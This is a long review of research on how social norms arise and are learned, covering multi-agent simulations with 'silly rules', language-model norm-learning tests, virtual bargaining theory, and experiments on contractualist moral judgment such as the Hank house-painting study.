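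An agent that can't tell marked agents from unmarked ones should fire only if its target is at least 57% likely to be marked, the point where the expected gain (15 × 0.57) about equals the expected loss (20 × 0.43). A forbidden berry adds 4 points and being punished subtracts 35, so ignoring the poison, eating one lowers an agent's expected score once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%. Agents therefore have little reason to comply until others have learned to punish reliably.

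Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: one with no forbidden berries, one where only the poisonous berry was forbidden, and one where agents were also marked for eating one kind of harmless berry. In the third condition, agents could learn which forbidden berry was poisonous only by working out the delayed effect. The researchers trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with rules, for about a billion steps.

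Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with either set of rules, because punishment follows a forbidden berry much sooner than the poison takes effect. After the initial learning, groups with rules also scored more in total than groups without them, even counting the points lost to punishment. This is a demanding test, since every correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points and every mistaken one lowers it by 55. To offset one correct punishment, agents have to eat about seven berries at full value that they would otherwise have eaten while poisoned.

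At first, agents ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more when a harmless berry was also forbidden, because there were twice as many forbidden kinds. But later, agents with two forbidden kinds ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, and they spent less time poisoned.

The benefit to the group as a whole was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Total reward did not differ significantly in the later periods. The 2020 version of the study suggests that maintaining a useless rule keeps reducing reward, or that agents avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly.

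### Why practice might carry over

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. To enforce a rule, an agent has to notice a mark, chase the offender and aim, whatever the offender ate, so practice at punishing agents for eating one berry helps with all the others. To comply, an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. With two forbidden berries, there are more offenders to practice on early in training. Once agents punish quickly and reliably, others can learn sooner what not to eat.

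The agents' behavior changed in an order that fits this account. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then hit marked ones more and more often, and only after that ate fewer forbidden berries.

The researchers also took agents out of training at various points and put each in a room containing only one object for up to 30 steps. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were faster to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. This test is useful because it shows what each agent had learned, without others around to influence it.

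The evidence that early punishment caused the later avoidance is weaker. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in 15 populations. The tests with single objects gave similar correlations, −0.86 without the silly rule and −0.46 with it. Köster and colleagues point out that populations with the silly rule nearly all punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate. But even the strong correlations could arise if some populations learned everything faster.

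The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the researchers chose which populations got the silly rule. It shows that the extra rule helped, though not necessarily through practice. The researchers could test the role of practice more directly by training agents to punish marked targets in a world without poison, then moving them to one where the only forbidden berry is poisonous. If practice explains the benefit, these agents should learn to avoid the poison at least as fast as agents with a silly rule.

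The explanation would also work if the second rule were useful. Forbidding a second poisonous berry should give agents just as much practice and prevent more harm. The experiment supports having more occasions for enforcement, and silly rules are one way to create them when a group has few important rules or people rarely break those rules.

In the earlier version of the study, some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later relapsed into firing at unmarked agents. No population with the silly rule relapsed, which may be another benefit of that rule. When the researchers varied the setting, the silly rule's benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more berry colors and a longer delay before the poison took effect. This makes sense, because more agents create more chances to punish, and a harder problem leaves more room for the rule to help. But the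 trends were uneven. For example, the benefit was largest with eight agents, not with nine or ten.

### Agents that learn what their group punishes

In the berry world, the researchers decided what counted as a violation, and the marks made violations visible. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that instead have to learn from public sanctions what their group disapproves of, which is determined by the group's own behavior.

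Whenever an agent has another within range, it chooses whether to zap the other agent. Zapping counts as disapproval, and holding back counts as approval. A public record stores each choice, along with what the agent making it could see at the time. Each agent uses this record to train a neural network classifier that estimates the probability that a member of the group would zap someone in a given scene. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to learning a city's driving customs from a database of when people honk.

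The agents also have a built-in reward for punishing as the group would. An agent gets a bonus for zapping someone when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50% or more, and a penalty for doing so when the probability is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the bonus. The agent learns to comply only to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes it for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

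One of the two games is a three-color version of the earlier simulation in which agents grow berries and all gain if the group settles on one color. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green. Agents would also rather eat than plant. The group therefore has to choose a color and then stop members from leaving the planting to others. In the other game, the group has to choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, and apples grow well only if most of the cleaning targets the same kind.

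Groups with the classifier and the motive did better in both games than groups of ordinary trial-and-error learners. In the berry game, the leading color came to cover more than half of the field on average, and total rewards rose. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and went up in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom agents zapped. In the berry game, agents that planted the dominant color were less likely to get zapped than agents that planted another color or didn't plant at all.

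Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to zap green planters slightly more often than others early on, the classifiers learn the pattern and the bonus strengthens it, which makes it easier for the classifiers to detect. Since the pattern starts by chance, it needn't be a good one, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. These norms resemble the functionless ones that arose among the Bayesian observers in the orchard, but those agents copied each other's compliance and didn't punish anyone.

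The researchers also changed parts of the design to see what mattered:

- They normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue, total rewards rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that a successful norm removes its own evidence. Once nobody breaks it, the classifier sees no more violations and may forget how the group treats them.
- When each agent could learn only from the sanctions it had seen for itself, groups still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with the public record.
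- When the bonus and the penalty were equal, rewards fell slightly.

If forgetting caused the decline, rules that people keep breaking may be useful because they remind people of enforcement. A silly rule could do this with few drawbacks, as long as breaking it hurts nobody. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test this, and they couldn't establish why the rewards fell.

Their classifier looks at a single image, so it can only learn norms whose violations leave a visible trace. To provide that trace, the researchers had agents take on the color of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and turn gray after eating. The classifier could not learn an obligation to act within 20 steps, like the cleaner's duty in the orchard.

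### What the agents start with

The three models require different things of their agents:

| Model | In place at the start | What agents have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | All the rules and payoffs, and the ability to punish | How many members are punishers |
| Köster and colleagues | Marks on violators, and a reward for punishing them | How to punish, and which berries lead to punishment |
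| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record of sanctions, a classifier to train on it, and a reward for punishing as the group does | What the group punishes, and how to avoid it |

The learning agents in the last two models have no concept of a rule. An agent in the berry world has learned to walk around pink berries, but it doesn't represent "pink berries are forbidden" as something that could be true or false, and it couldn't tell a newcomer what the rules are. The classifier comes a little closer, since it divides behavior into what the group approves of and what it doesn't. The Bayesian newcomer can apply a rule to a case unlike any it has met by checking whether the case meets the rule's conditions, but neither of these agents could.

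However, these models don't need a list of candidate rules, and they can explain why agents comply, whereas the orchard model gives the newcomer a built-in motive to do so. Agents in the berry world comply because others punish violations, and those others punish because doing so earns them reward.

That still leaves the question of why punishing benefits the punisher. Köster and colleagues say they supplied a "hefty reward" for it and haven't shown that punishment would evolve. They suggest that people might get such a reward from a slight tendency to punish what others punish, combined with sanctions against those who fail to do so. Without such a reward, an agent in the berry world would lose 20 points every time it fired and would soon stop.

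Researchers disagree about how strong this motive is in people. In economic games, people often pay to punish someone who broke a norm, even when they are unlikely to get the money back. But *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement about whether people do the same outside such games, or outside the Western, industrialized societies where most of the experiments take place. A weaker motive would make agents learn enforcement more slowly. Extra practice could then be more valuable, or the agents might never learn to punish at all. Köster and colleagues could find out which by lowering the reward in steps.

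How much silly rules harm agents also depends on choices the researchers made. Giving up one harmless berry in 24 is no hardship when food is plentiful. The benefit might disappear if the forbidden food were a staple, or if agents had to spend hours a day on a ritual. Köster and colleagues show that silly rules can do more good than harm under some conditions. They don't claim to have shown why human societies have such rules, and finding out how common those conditions are would require evidence about people.

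### Do people need the practice?

None of the three studies tested people. A related paper, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, examines whether people who watch others punish some violations can extract general rules of enforcement and apply them to unfamiliar violations. Such informal rules about how to enforce other norms are called metanorms. As the title indicates, people do adapt how they punish after watching others. This supports the idea that enforcement carries over from one norm to another, although these people learn by watching, while the agents in the berry world improve by enforcing norms themselves.

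Research on children seems to suggest the opposite. Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that children's early enforcement builds on their early compliance. In her view, much of this enforcement is very simple. Children see normal behavior often, and people tend to like what is familiar. Unexpected behavior makes children uncomfortable, so they are less friendly to whoever does it. Enforcing norms in this way doesn't take much practice.

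The two accounts may not conflict, because they start from different situations. In the berry world, nobody knows how to punish when training begins, so the group has to learn how before anyone has a reason to comply. A child is born among adults who have been enforcing rules for decades, and can learn to comply long before she corrects anyone else. This difference limits what we can learn about human societies from the berry world, since few have had to learn enforcement from nothing. The practice effect seems more relevant to new groups whose members don't yet know how to challenge each other, such as an online forum in its first month.

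An experiment with people could follow the design quite closely. Players would gather food in an online game in which one kind does delayed harm, and the game would mark anyone who ate it. Half of the groups would also have a rule against eating a harmless food. If people already know how to punish, the extra rule should only take up their time. The experimenters could also test the information account by asking players how many of their group they expect to punish a violation of the important rule, and checking whether players in groups with the silly rule answer more accurately.

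### Language models and silly rules

Researchers have recently also started using silly rules to test whether language models can learn norms they couldn't have read about. Li and colleagues chose arbitrary norms for *NormGym* for this reason, and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Reading the Room* with norms about how to write.

In their setup, a small language model tries to answer difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by debating with two other models. Those two follow one of 48 hidden norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the small model breaks the norm, they punish it by replying only "No response", without explaining what it did wrong. Wynn and colleagues think this kind of punishment is typical of human life, where people often express disapproval through silence or avoidance.

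A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norms, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. It did considerably better with an added component that analyzed examples of the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. Results still varied a lot with the type of norm and the model the component used.

The researchers then gave the other models some habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the other models also habitually included a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer inferred that every response must contain all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the true norm, the more irrelevant habits it copied. Components that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less, but the copying persisted even when the researchers penalized unnecessary imitation.

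Children copy pointless actions too, as the trash-bag experiment showed. Wynn and colleagues argue that children do so because they take the actions for norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks. The language models didn't make these distinctions, but this may be due as much to the evidence they had as to the models themselves. The other debaters never broke the norm, so the newcomer couldn't see anyone else get sanctioned. It could tell the norm from the habits only by leaving something out and seeing whether the others still answered. In *NormGym*, at least one other agent breaks the norm in every learning period and everyone can see the sanction, so a newcomer can learn what the community punishes without breaking the norm itself.

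Making sanctions public helps only if learners use the information. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did better with the whole group's sanctions than with only those they had seen themselves, but the language models in *NormGym* learned mostly from their own violations and little from what happened to others.

Neither test lets the newcomer practice enforcing rules. In *NormGym* it can only move or wait, and the debates contain no violations for it to punish. Yet Li and colleagues include the ability to adjust one's own sanctioning in normative competence, and agents in the berry world learned to sanction before they learned to comply. It is still an open question whether a language model would learn a community's important rules faster if it first had to help enforce a silly one.

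## Imagined bargaining in games and in choices with real money

In the models so far, a newcomer learns norms from what other people do or punish. But two strangers carrying a table up a staircase may have nobody to learn from. They usually manage with hardly a word, and either would be annoyed if the other let go halfway. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people in this position use virtual bargaining, meaning that they do what they would have agreed to do if they had talked it over.

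The idea began as an answer to a problem in game theory, and psychologists have since turned it into a theory of moral judgment.

### Choosing among equilibria

In the Hi–Lo game, two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo" without communicating. If both choose Hi, each gets $10. If both choose Lo, each gets $1, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. People overwhelmingly choose Hi, but it's hard to explain why. Both choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Lo, because a player who expects her partner to choose Lo does best to choose it too. She can't decide by predicting her partner's choice, because he is trying to predict hers.

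*Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014) suggests that players escape this loop by asking what they would agree on if they could talk. In Hi–Lo the answer is obvious to both players, and each knows that the other sees it, so they can act as if they had already agreed.

When the players' interests conflict, the theory needs some measure of how good a bargain is. Misyak and Chater provisionally use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the highest value of

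(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs from an agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their fallback points, the payoffs they get without one. In other words, it maximizes the product of their gains.

In one of Misyak and Chater's examples, the players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays them 9 and 10, and the other pays them 12 and 1. The player who would get 1 would never agree to the second option, so they should both choose the first. But the first option also has the higher total, so players who simply maximized the sum would choose it too. Another of their examples separates the two theories:

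| Options | Products | Sums | Favored by the product | Favored by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10, or 12 and 1 | 90 and 12 | 19 and 13 | First | First |
| 5 and 5, or 10 and 1 | 25 and 10 | 10 and 11 | First | Second |

This assumes that the players can't share the money afterwards. If they could, and trusted each other to do it, they would choose the larger total and divide it.

Using the product also means the players don't have to compare benefits between people. Suppose we measured the second player's payoffs in units a tenth of the size, so that the options in the last row became 5 and 50, or 10 and 10. The first option's product would still be 2.5 times the second's. But the first option would now have the larger sum, where before the second did, even though the players' situation hadn't changed.

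### A bargain that isn't an equilibrium

Misyak and Chater also claim that people can settle on a bargain that isn't a Nash equilibrium, as long as it is *feasible*, meaning that neither player can gain at the other's expense by breaking it.

In Misyak and Chater's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 40 and her partner gets 10. Mutual cooperation isn't feasible, because either player could exploit the other by defecting. Misyak and Chater acknowledge that virtual bargaining therefore doesn't explain why people so often cooperate in such games.

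The next version of the game has a third move, the boobytrap. It works like cooperation but earns 1 unit less, and anyone who defects against it gets −100. In standard theory nobody should set the trap, because plain cooperation always earns 1 more. Knowing this, both players should defect. But if they could talk, they could agree to both set traps, for 29 each. Either could then back out by cooperating without a trap, but this would not harm the other. They could do better still by setting traps in just over one game in 14 and cooperating in the rest. Defecting would then earn slightly less than the 30 from cooperating, since at exactly one game in 14 it would earn 40 × 13/14 − 100 × 1/14 = 30.

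Misyak and Chater had 18 students play for money with a new anonymous partner in each game. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the students defected 92.5% of the time. When both players could also set traps, they defected 8.9% of the time, set traps 21.7% of the time and otherwise cooperated. Mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium, never occurred in the 90 games with traps.

This is a large effect, but theories other than virtual bargaining can also explain it. Players who make random errors will set some traps by accident, and a few traps are enough to deter defection. Misyak and Chater propose a test with a milder trap that leaves a defector with 25. If the other payoffs stayed the same, players would have to set this trap at least two-thirds of the time to deter defection, so virtual bargainers should set traps more often than they cooperate without one. Error-prone players should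 do the opposite, since setting the trap always gives them a lower payoff than cooperating without it.

Some players might also enjoy seeing a partner lose. If so, they should set just as many traps when a coin flip determines the partner's moves, whereas virtual bargainers should set fewer, because a partner whose moves are random can't keep to an agreement. Misyak and Chater left both tests to later work.

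### Where unwritten rules might come from

Misyak and colleagues argue that virtual bargains give rise to many unwritten rules. The people carrying the table follow a surprisingly long list of them. For example, neither may drop the table without warning, but both may put it down if a fire alarm goes off. Nobody could write out all these rules in advance, but on this account people can work out each one when they need it, by considering what they would have agreed to.

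Rules accumulate because earlier bargains influence later ones. If a singer and a support band split the money equally after one concert, both will expect an equal split after the next, and either would be outraged if the other demanded more. Some bargains also depend on others. Children playing soccer can pass the ball only because they already agree on where the goals are and what being on a team involves.

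For this to work, the relevant facts must be *common knowledge*. Each person has to know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. If only one of them has noticed wet paint on the table, they can't rely on the bargain they would reach if both knew about it.

This requirement leads to a testable prediction. Suppose Ann and Ben have settled on an arrangement, and Ben then works with Carl, who knows nothing about it. Ben will tend to repeat the arrangement with Carl if he follows precedents just because they come to mind, but he has less reason to if he follows them because both partners know about them.

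*Unwritten rules* is a theoretical essay, and its claim about society goes far beyond the experimental evidence. The account works best for rules that benefit everyone involved. It's less clear why anyone would agree to a silly rule such as the Awá ban on brightly colored arrows. The formal version is also based only on payoffs, so it can't predict whether a country will drive on the left or the right, or which ranking of colors a pair of players will settle on in Mohan and Biro's experiment.

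Imagined bargaining also cannot replace observation. The woman who moved to the apple village could imagine a sensible rule about the trees by the path, but the villagers might follow a different one.

### Choices with real money

*Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2022) reports five experiments with 3,636 participants. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They designed a game in which the right choice differs depending on whether morality is based on rules, outcomes or agreement.

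The same researchers explain the game in *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, a poster about three experiments with 2,764 participants. There are ten lottery tickets, one of which wins a real payment. Player 1 starts with three tickets and Player 2 with two. The other five go to nobody unless Player 1 destroys one of Player 2's tickets. Player 1 has four options:

- *Refuse* leaves Player 2's property alone, as a strict rule would require.
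- *Donate* maximizes the players' total expected payoff.
- *Keep* maximizes Player 1's own expected payoff.
- *Split* shares the five tickets in a way that Player 2 couldn't reasonably reject. For example, if Player 1 takes three of the five and gives Player 2 the other two, they end up with six and three tickets, so both gain.

Many participants chose Split or Keep, and far fewer chose Refuse or Donate. Most judged Split the most morally acceptable option, but fewer chose it, as one would expect if some people believed splitting was right and kept the tickets anyway. Participants made more agreement-based choices after the researchers prompted them to think in moral terms, and fewer when the game made it less obvious that their choice affected Player 2. A version with monetary tokens instead of lottery tickets gave the same main results.

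Someone who just liked sharing would also choose Split, so these results don't show that anyone imagined a negotiation. In the third experiment, which had 355 participants, the researchers asked some of them to imagine that the two players could talk and decide together, and to pick the option the players would choose. These participants then made more agreement-based decisions themselves.

This shows that imagining a conversation can change what people do with real money at stake. But participants were asked to imagine one, so the result doesn't show that people do so unprompted. Some may also have chosen Split for themselves only to be consistent with their previous answer.

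*Contractualist tendencies and reasoning in moral judgment and decision making* (2024), a later report on the project, covers five experiments with 4,103 participants. Its conclusions are more cautious than those in the 2022 abstract, which said that agreement, consent and mutual interests "heavily shape" people's decisions. Many participants made the choices an agreement would recommend, but the report found evidence of reasoning about agreements in only some.

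### Adding benefits or multiplying them

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the product against the sum directly. Participants read about three equally large groups of people and three proposals from a local health department, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
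|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favors the second proposal and the product favors the third. When each benefit could be only 1, 51 or 101, the sum and product disagreed in under 1% of the possible scenarios (162 of 19,657), but when benefits could fall anywhere between 1 and 101, they disagreed in about 17%. In three existing datasets, the share ranged from 0.7% to 15%.

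Some scenarios had only three possible benefits, and the sum and the product led to different answers. In these, participants who saw only the numbers gave answers that matched the product 54% of the time and the sum 17% of the time. Among participants who also saw charts of the proposals, 67% to 76% of answers matched the product. One chart showed each proposal's total as an area, but it didn't lead people to favor the sum.

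The charts mattered because the task was difficult. When the sum and the product favored the same proposal, participants without charts chose it 42% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected from guessing. Participants with charts chose it 64% to 76% of the time.

A preference for equality could also explain why people liked the third proposal. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the product with a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and with a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. The product predicted people's choices better than the first rule, and better than the second at every penalty size where the two made different predictions.

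Moore and colleagues don't think participants multiplied the numbers in their heads, and how they reached their answers is an open question. Asking participants for the best compromise may also have led them to favor the product, because a compromise is something all sides can accept. They might have given the sum more weight if the researchers had asked which proposal the health department should adopt.

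The study also included language models, and one of them, GPT-4 from 2023, favored the product even more strongly than people did. But in the scenarios with only three possible benefits, GPT-4 mostly did no better than chance when the sum and the product agreed, so its preference is hard to interpret.

### Does bargaining power buy moral leeway?

The three groups in each of those scenarios had equal standing. In real negotiations, whoever has less to lose usually gets better terms. If people judge right and wrong by imagining a bargain, they should give that person more leeway. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this prediction in five preregistered experiments with 3,025 Americans, reported in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*.

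In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ring is worth 100 to Frank, the watch is worth 10 to Sam, and climbing down costs either of them 5. If Frank goes, he gains 95 and Sam gains 10, a product of 950. If Sam goes, Frank gains 100 and Sam gains 5, a product of 500. The Nash solution is the option with the larger product, so Frank goes down. The total gain is 105 either way, so someone who cared only about the total wouldn't mind who went.

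Participants rated how appropriate it was for one of the two to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it himself. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 as neutral. In most of the first set of stories, the characters had different amounts at stake. In the second set, one character, such as a businessman who could easily find another partner, had better alternatives if they failed to agree. For the second set, the table gives the average of five similar moral ratings.

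| | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, first set of stories | 60.3 | 42.1 |
| Refusing, first set of stories | 53.2 | 32.2 |
| Asking, second set of stories | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Refusing, second set of stories | 40.9 | 31.9 |

On average, participants gave the stronger party more leeway in all four comparisons, although in the third the difference was small and was slightly reversed in one of the five stories. They didn't approve of using that power, since they rated the stronger party's refusal as roughly neutral in the first set of stories and negatively in the second.

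Le Pargneux and Cushman also found that a refusal by the weaker party seemed hardly any worse when he had more at stake, though they had expected it to seem worse. When they raised one character's possible bonus from $1,000 to $10,000 and then $100,000, and made similar changes to the other stories, the average rating went from 32.8 to 30.8 to 31.3. This needn't count against the theory. Nobody can do half of the climb, so Frank going down maximizes the product whether the ring is worth 20 or 2,000.

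The results also fit a simpler principle, that whoever benefits most from a job should do it. Frank gets more out of the climb than Sam does, so people could think he should go even if they never considered what either could demand in a negotiation. The much smaller effects in the second set of stories somewhat support this explanation, because those characters often wanted much the same thing and differed mainly in how easily they could walk away. But the two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

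### When the imagined bargain is unfair

Many people would object that an agreement can result from unfair power, and that we learn little about what is right from what someone would agree to under pressure. The problem appears in Misyak and colleagues' own example, where a despot and a servant have to move a table together. Both know that any bargain would follow the despot's wishes, so the servant takes the longer walk without being told.

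The formula for the Nash solution has the same feature. Suppose two neighbors, a man and a woman, can pick ten baskets of apples together and none alone. The product is highest if they take five each. If he could pick four baskets alone, it would be highest with seven for him and three for her. Now suppose he can't pick any alone, but threatens to steal four baskets from her cellar if they don't agree. This raises his fallback to 4 and lowers hers to −4. The product is now highest if he takes nine and she takes one, so he gets more by threatening her than he would by having the honest alternative of picking four alone.

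One reply is that virtual bargaining is meant to describe how people judge, so it may produce unfair judgments because people do. Le Pargneux and Cushman's results partly support this. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, they conclude that reducing inequality may require going against some of our moral intuitions. But their stories involve no threats. Finding that many participants thought it fine for the thief to take nine baskets would be much stronger evidence that people's moral judgments follow bargaining power, but that result would be surprising.

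Other replies change the imagined bargain. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that agreement-based models conflate two traditions. Contractarians, following Hobbes, imagine people who pursue their own advantage from their current positions. Contractualists in the narrower, Kantian sense imagine people who must justify their principles to one another as equals. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar want the models to include standards of fairness and differences between individuals. Scanlon's test could supply such a standard, since the servant could reasonably reject a principle that lets the despot's threats decide who does the work. For cases where designers use the agreement-based approach to choose principles for AI systems, Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing it on impartial deliberation.

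These changes make the theory more attractive as ethics, but they may also make it a less accurate description of how people judge. If people judged as though behind a veil of ignorance, the leeway they gave Frank and Sam should not have depended on who had more to lose.

People may also reason differently depending on the situation, and a key difference may be whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest this in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, where they try to reconcile the effects of power with the widespread evidence that people favor equal shares. It would explain why people might accept hard terms between business partners that they would condemn between friends. To make predictions from this idea, though, a modeler needs a way to tell in advance which situations people will treat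 as bargaining.

A modeler could also keep the bargaining and ignore threats when setting the fallback point. With the two apple pickers, this returns both fallbacks to zero and restores the equal split. But to call the man's plan theft, the modeler has to assume that the baskets in the cellar belong to the woman, which means assuming a norm about property before the bargaining begins.

### What a virtual bargainer needs to know

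To imagine a bargain, a person has to know, at least roughly, whom it affects and what each of them wants. The orchard newcomer started with similar knowledge of other agents' desires, but people have to infer it. Even small children can do this to some extent, and some worked out that someone preferred blue flowers.

A virtual bargainer also needs a fallback point for each person. This often depends on existing norms, as in the stolen baskets example, so a model that infers norms from observation could supply part of what a bargaining model assumes. Levine and colleagues apply virtual bargaining to cases where such a norm already exists and someone might break it in return for compensation.

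Finally, the parties need a shared idea of what counts as a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution is one candidate. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that it comes close to what American adults think, but they didn't test people elsewhere. If communities differ on this, two strangers could know each other's preferences and alternatives perfectly and still imagine different agreements. They would then have to talk. People can also talk, or use a shortcut such as a familiar rule, when imagining everyone's point of view would take too much effort.

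## Breaking a property rule when the owner would have agreed

The woman in the apple village knows the rule against picking apples on other people's land, but her neighbor would surely want her to save his crop from the frost. Levine and colleagues tested whether people use virtual bargaining to judge cases like this, where the person a rule protects would probably agree to an exception.

The story used in their experiments dates from 2018, when Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reported a first version of the work in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*. In the story, a wealthy stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his next-door neighbor's house blue. The neighbor is on vacation and Hank can't reach him for a week, but the stranger wants an answer today. If Hank refuses, the stranger leaves and nothing changes.

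The usual property rule requires Hank to refuse, but the neighbor might be delighted to come home to a blue house and half a million dollars.

### What the models predict

Under the agreement-based model, Hank may paint the house if he and his neighbor would have reached a deal had they been able to talk. Hank would normally give the neighbor a share of the money, called a *side-payment*, as part of the deal.

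The rival models are based on rules, outcomes or preferences. A strict rule forbids Hank to touch the house under any circumstances, while a more lenient one treats greater damage as a worse violation but still does not factor in the money. Outcome-based models allow the act if it does more good than harm in total. Preference-based models allow it if it satisfies Hank's own preferences, which include some concern for his neighbor's welfare.

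| Model | Effect of a larger offer | Effect of greater damage | What Hank should pay the neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | None | None | No prediction |
| Lenient rule | None | Less acceptable | No prediction |
| Outcome-based, simple | More acceptable | Less acceptable | Any amount, including nothing |
| Outcome-based, with diminishing returns | More acceptable | Less acceptable | About half the money |
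| Preference-based | More acceptable | Less acceptable | More for greater damage, up to the full offer |
| Agreement-based | More acceptable | Less acceptable | The cost of the damage or half the money, or the full offer if it doesn't cover the damage |

"Diminishing returns" means that an extra dollar does less good for someone who already has a lot of them.

Suppose the stranger offers $100,000, and the neighbor would want at least $5,000 to have his house painted blue. Under a strict rule, Hank must refuse. Under the lenient rule, painting the house is as bad as it would be for $1,000. On the simple outcome-based model, he may paint it, because the total gain is $95,000, and keep all the money. If the model assumes that money has diminishing returns, he should give the neighbor about half, since the money does the most good if two equally wealthy neighbors share it. On the preference-based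 model, he should pay an amount that depends on how much he cares about his neighbor, which would equal $5,000 only by coincidence.

Under the agreement-based model, the $100,000 is more than enough for a deal. Hank owes the neighbor $5,000 if the neighbor would settle for being no worse off, or $50,000 if the neighbor would hold out for half, which he could do because the deal needs his consent. If the stranger offers only $1,000, no deal is possible and Hank should refuse. If he paints the house anyway, he owes the neighbor the whole $1,000.

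If Hank pays the neighbor an amount *s*, he gains 100,000 − *s* and the neighbor gains *s* − 5,000. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of these gains, so Hank pays $52,500, rather than $5,000 or $50,000, and each gains $47,500. If the two were equally wealthy before, this payment also leaves them equally wealthy afterwards. Someone who maximizes total benefit with diminishing returns could therefore choose the same payment as a Nash bargainer, so researchers can't tell from payments between equally wealthy neighbors which of the two a participant is.

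### Ten kinds of damage

In Study 1, 360 participants in six groups of 60 judged whether Hank could carry out the stranger's request. Five groups read that the stranger offered $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. The sixth group read that he threatened to kill Hank's son.

Everyone judged ten requests. Four were to put blue paint on the mailbox, the outside of the front door, the inside of the front door or the whole house. The others were to cut down a tree, break all the windows, spill bleach on the lawn, smear dog mess on the front steps, paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter, or demolish the house.

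A separate group of 100 participants estimated the minimum amount Hank would accept to have each kind of damage done to his own property. Levine and colleagues describe the answers as the compensation these participants would demand themselves, but the question was about Hank.

The answers varied widely. One owner might be happy with a blue mailbox, while another might treasure a mailbox that his grandfather made by hand. Hank's story includes nothing about how attached the neighbor is to the mailbox, so the researchers assumed that participants would cautiously imagine a fairly demanding owner. The researchers therefore used the 90th percentile of the stated amounts, which would satisfy about 90 owners in 100. Other percentiles gave similar results.

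They then ran a regression on the 50 combinations of a money offer and a kind of damage, predicting the log odds of a "yes" from the logarithm of the offer (coefficient 0.136) and the logarithm of the compensation demanded (coefficient −0.212). Both effects were significant (p < 0.0001).

To see what these coefficients mean, suppose that 30% of participants would let Hank paint the house for $10,000. (The percentage is invented, and the calculation assumes natural logarithms.) Raising the offer to $1 million multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.87, so about 45% would accept. If the offer stays at $10,000 but the damage is of a kind for which owners demand 100 times as much, the odds are multiplied by 0.38, and 14% would accept. If the offer and the demand both rise a hundredfold, 23% would accept.

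The last figure is lower than 30%, even though the ratio of the offer to the damage is the same. Participants gave more weight to the damage than to the money, whereas someone who considered only this ratio would weigh them equally. The design may be partly responsible, because each participant could compare ten kinds of damage but saw only one offer.

The two effects are evidence against both rule-based models as accounts of the average judgment. The other models all predict both effects, so the effects don't help distinguish between them.

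### The participants who always refused

Rules mattered to many participants, since 59.7% judged every case they saw impermissible. Levine and colleagues interpret this as following a strict rule, but some of these people may have been using virtual bargaining. Someone who saw only the $100 offer would also have had to reject almost every case under the agreement-based model, because nearly every kind of damage would cost more than $100.

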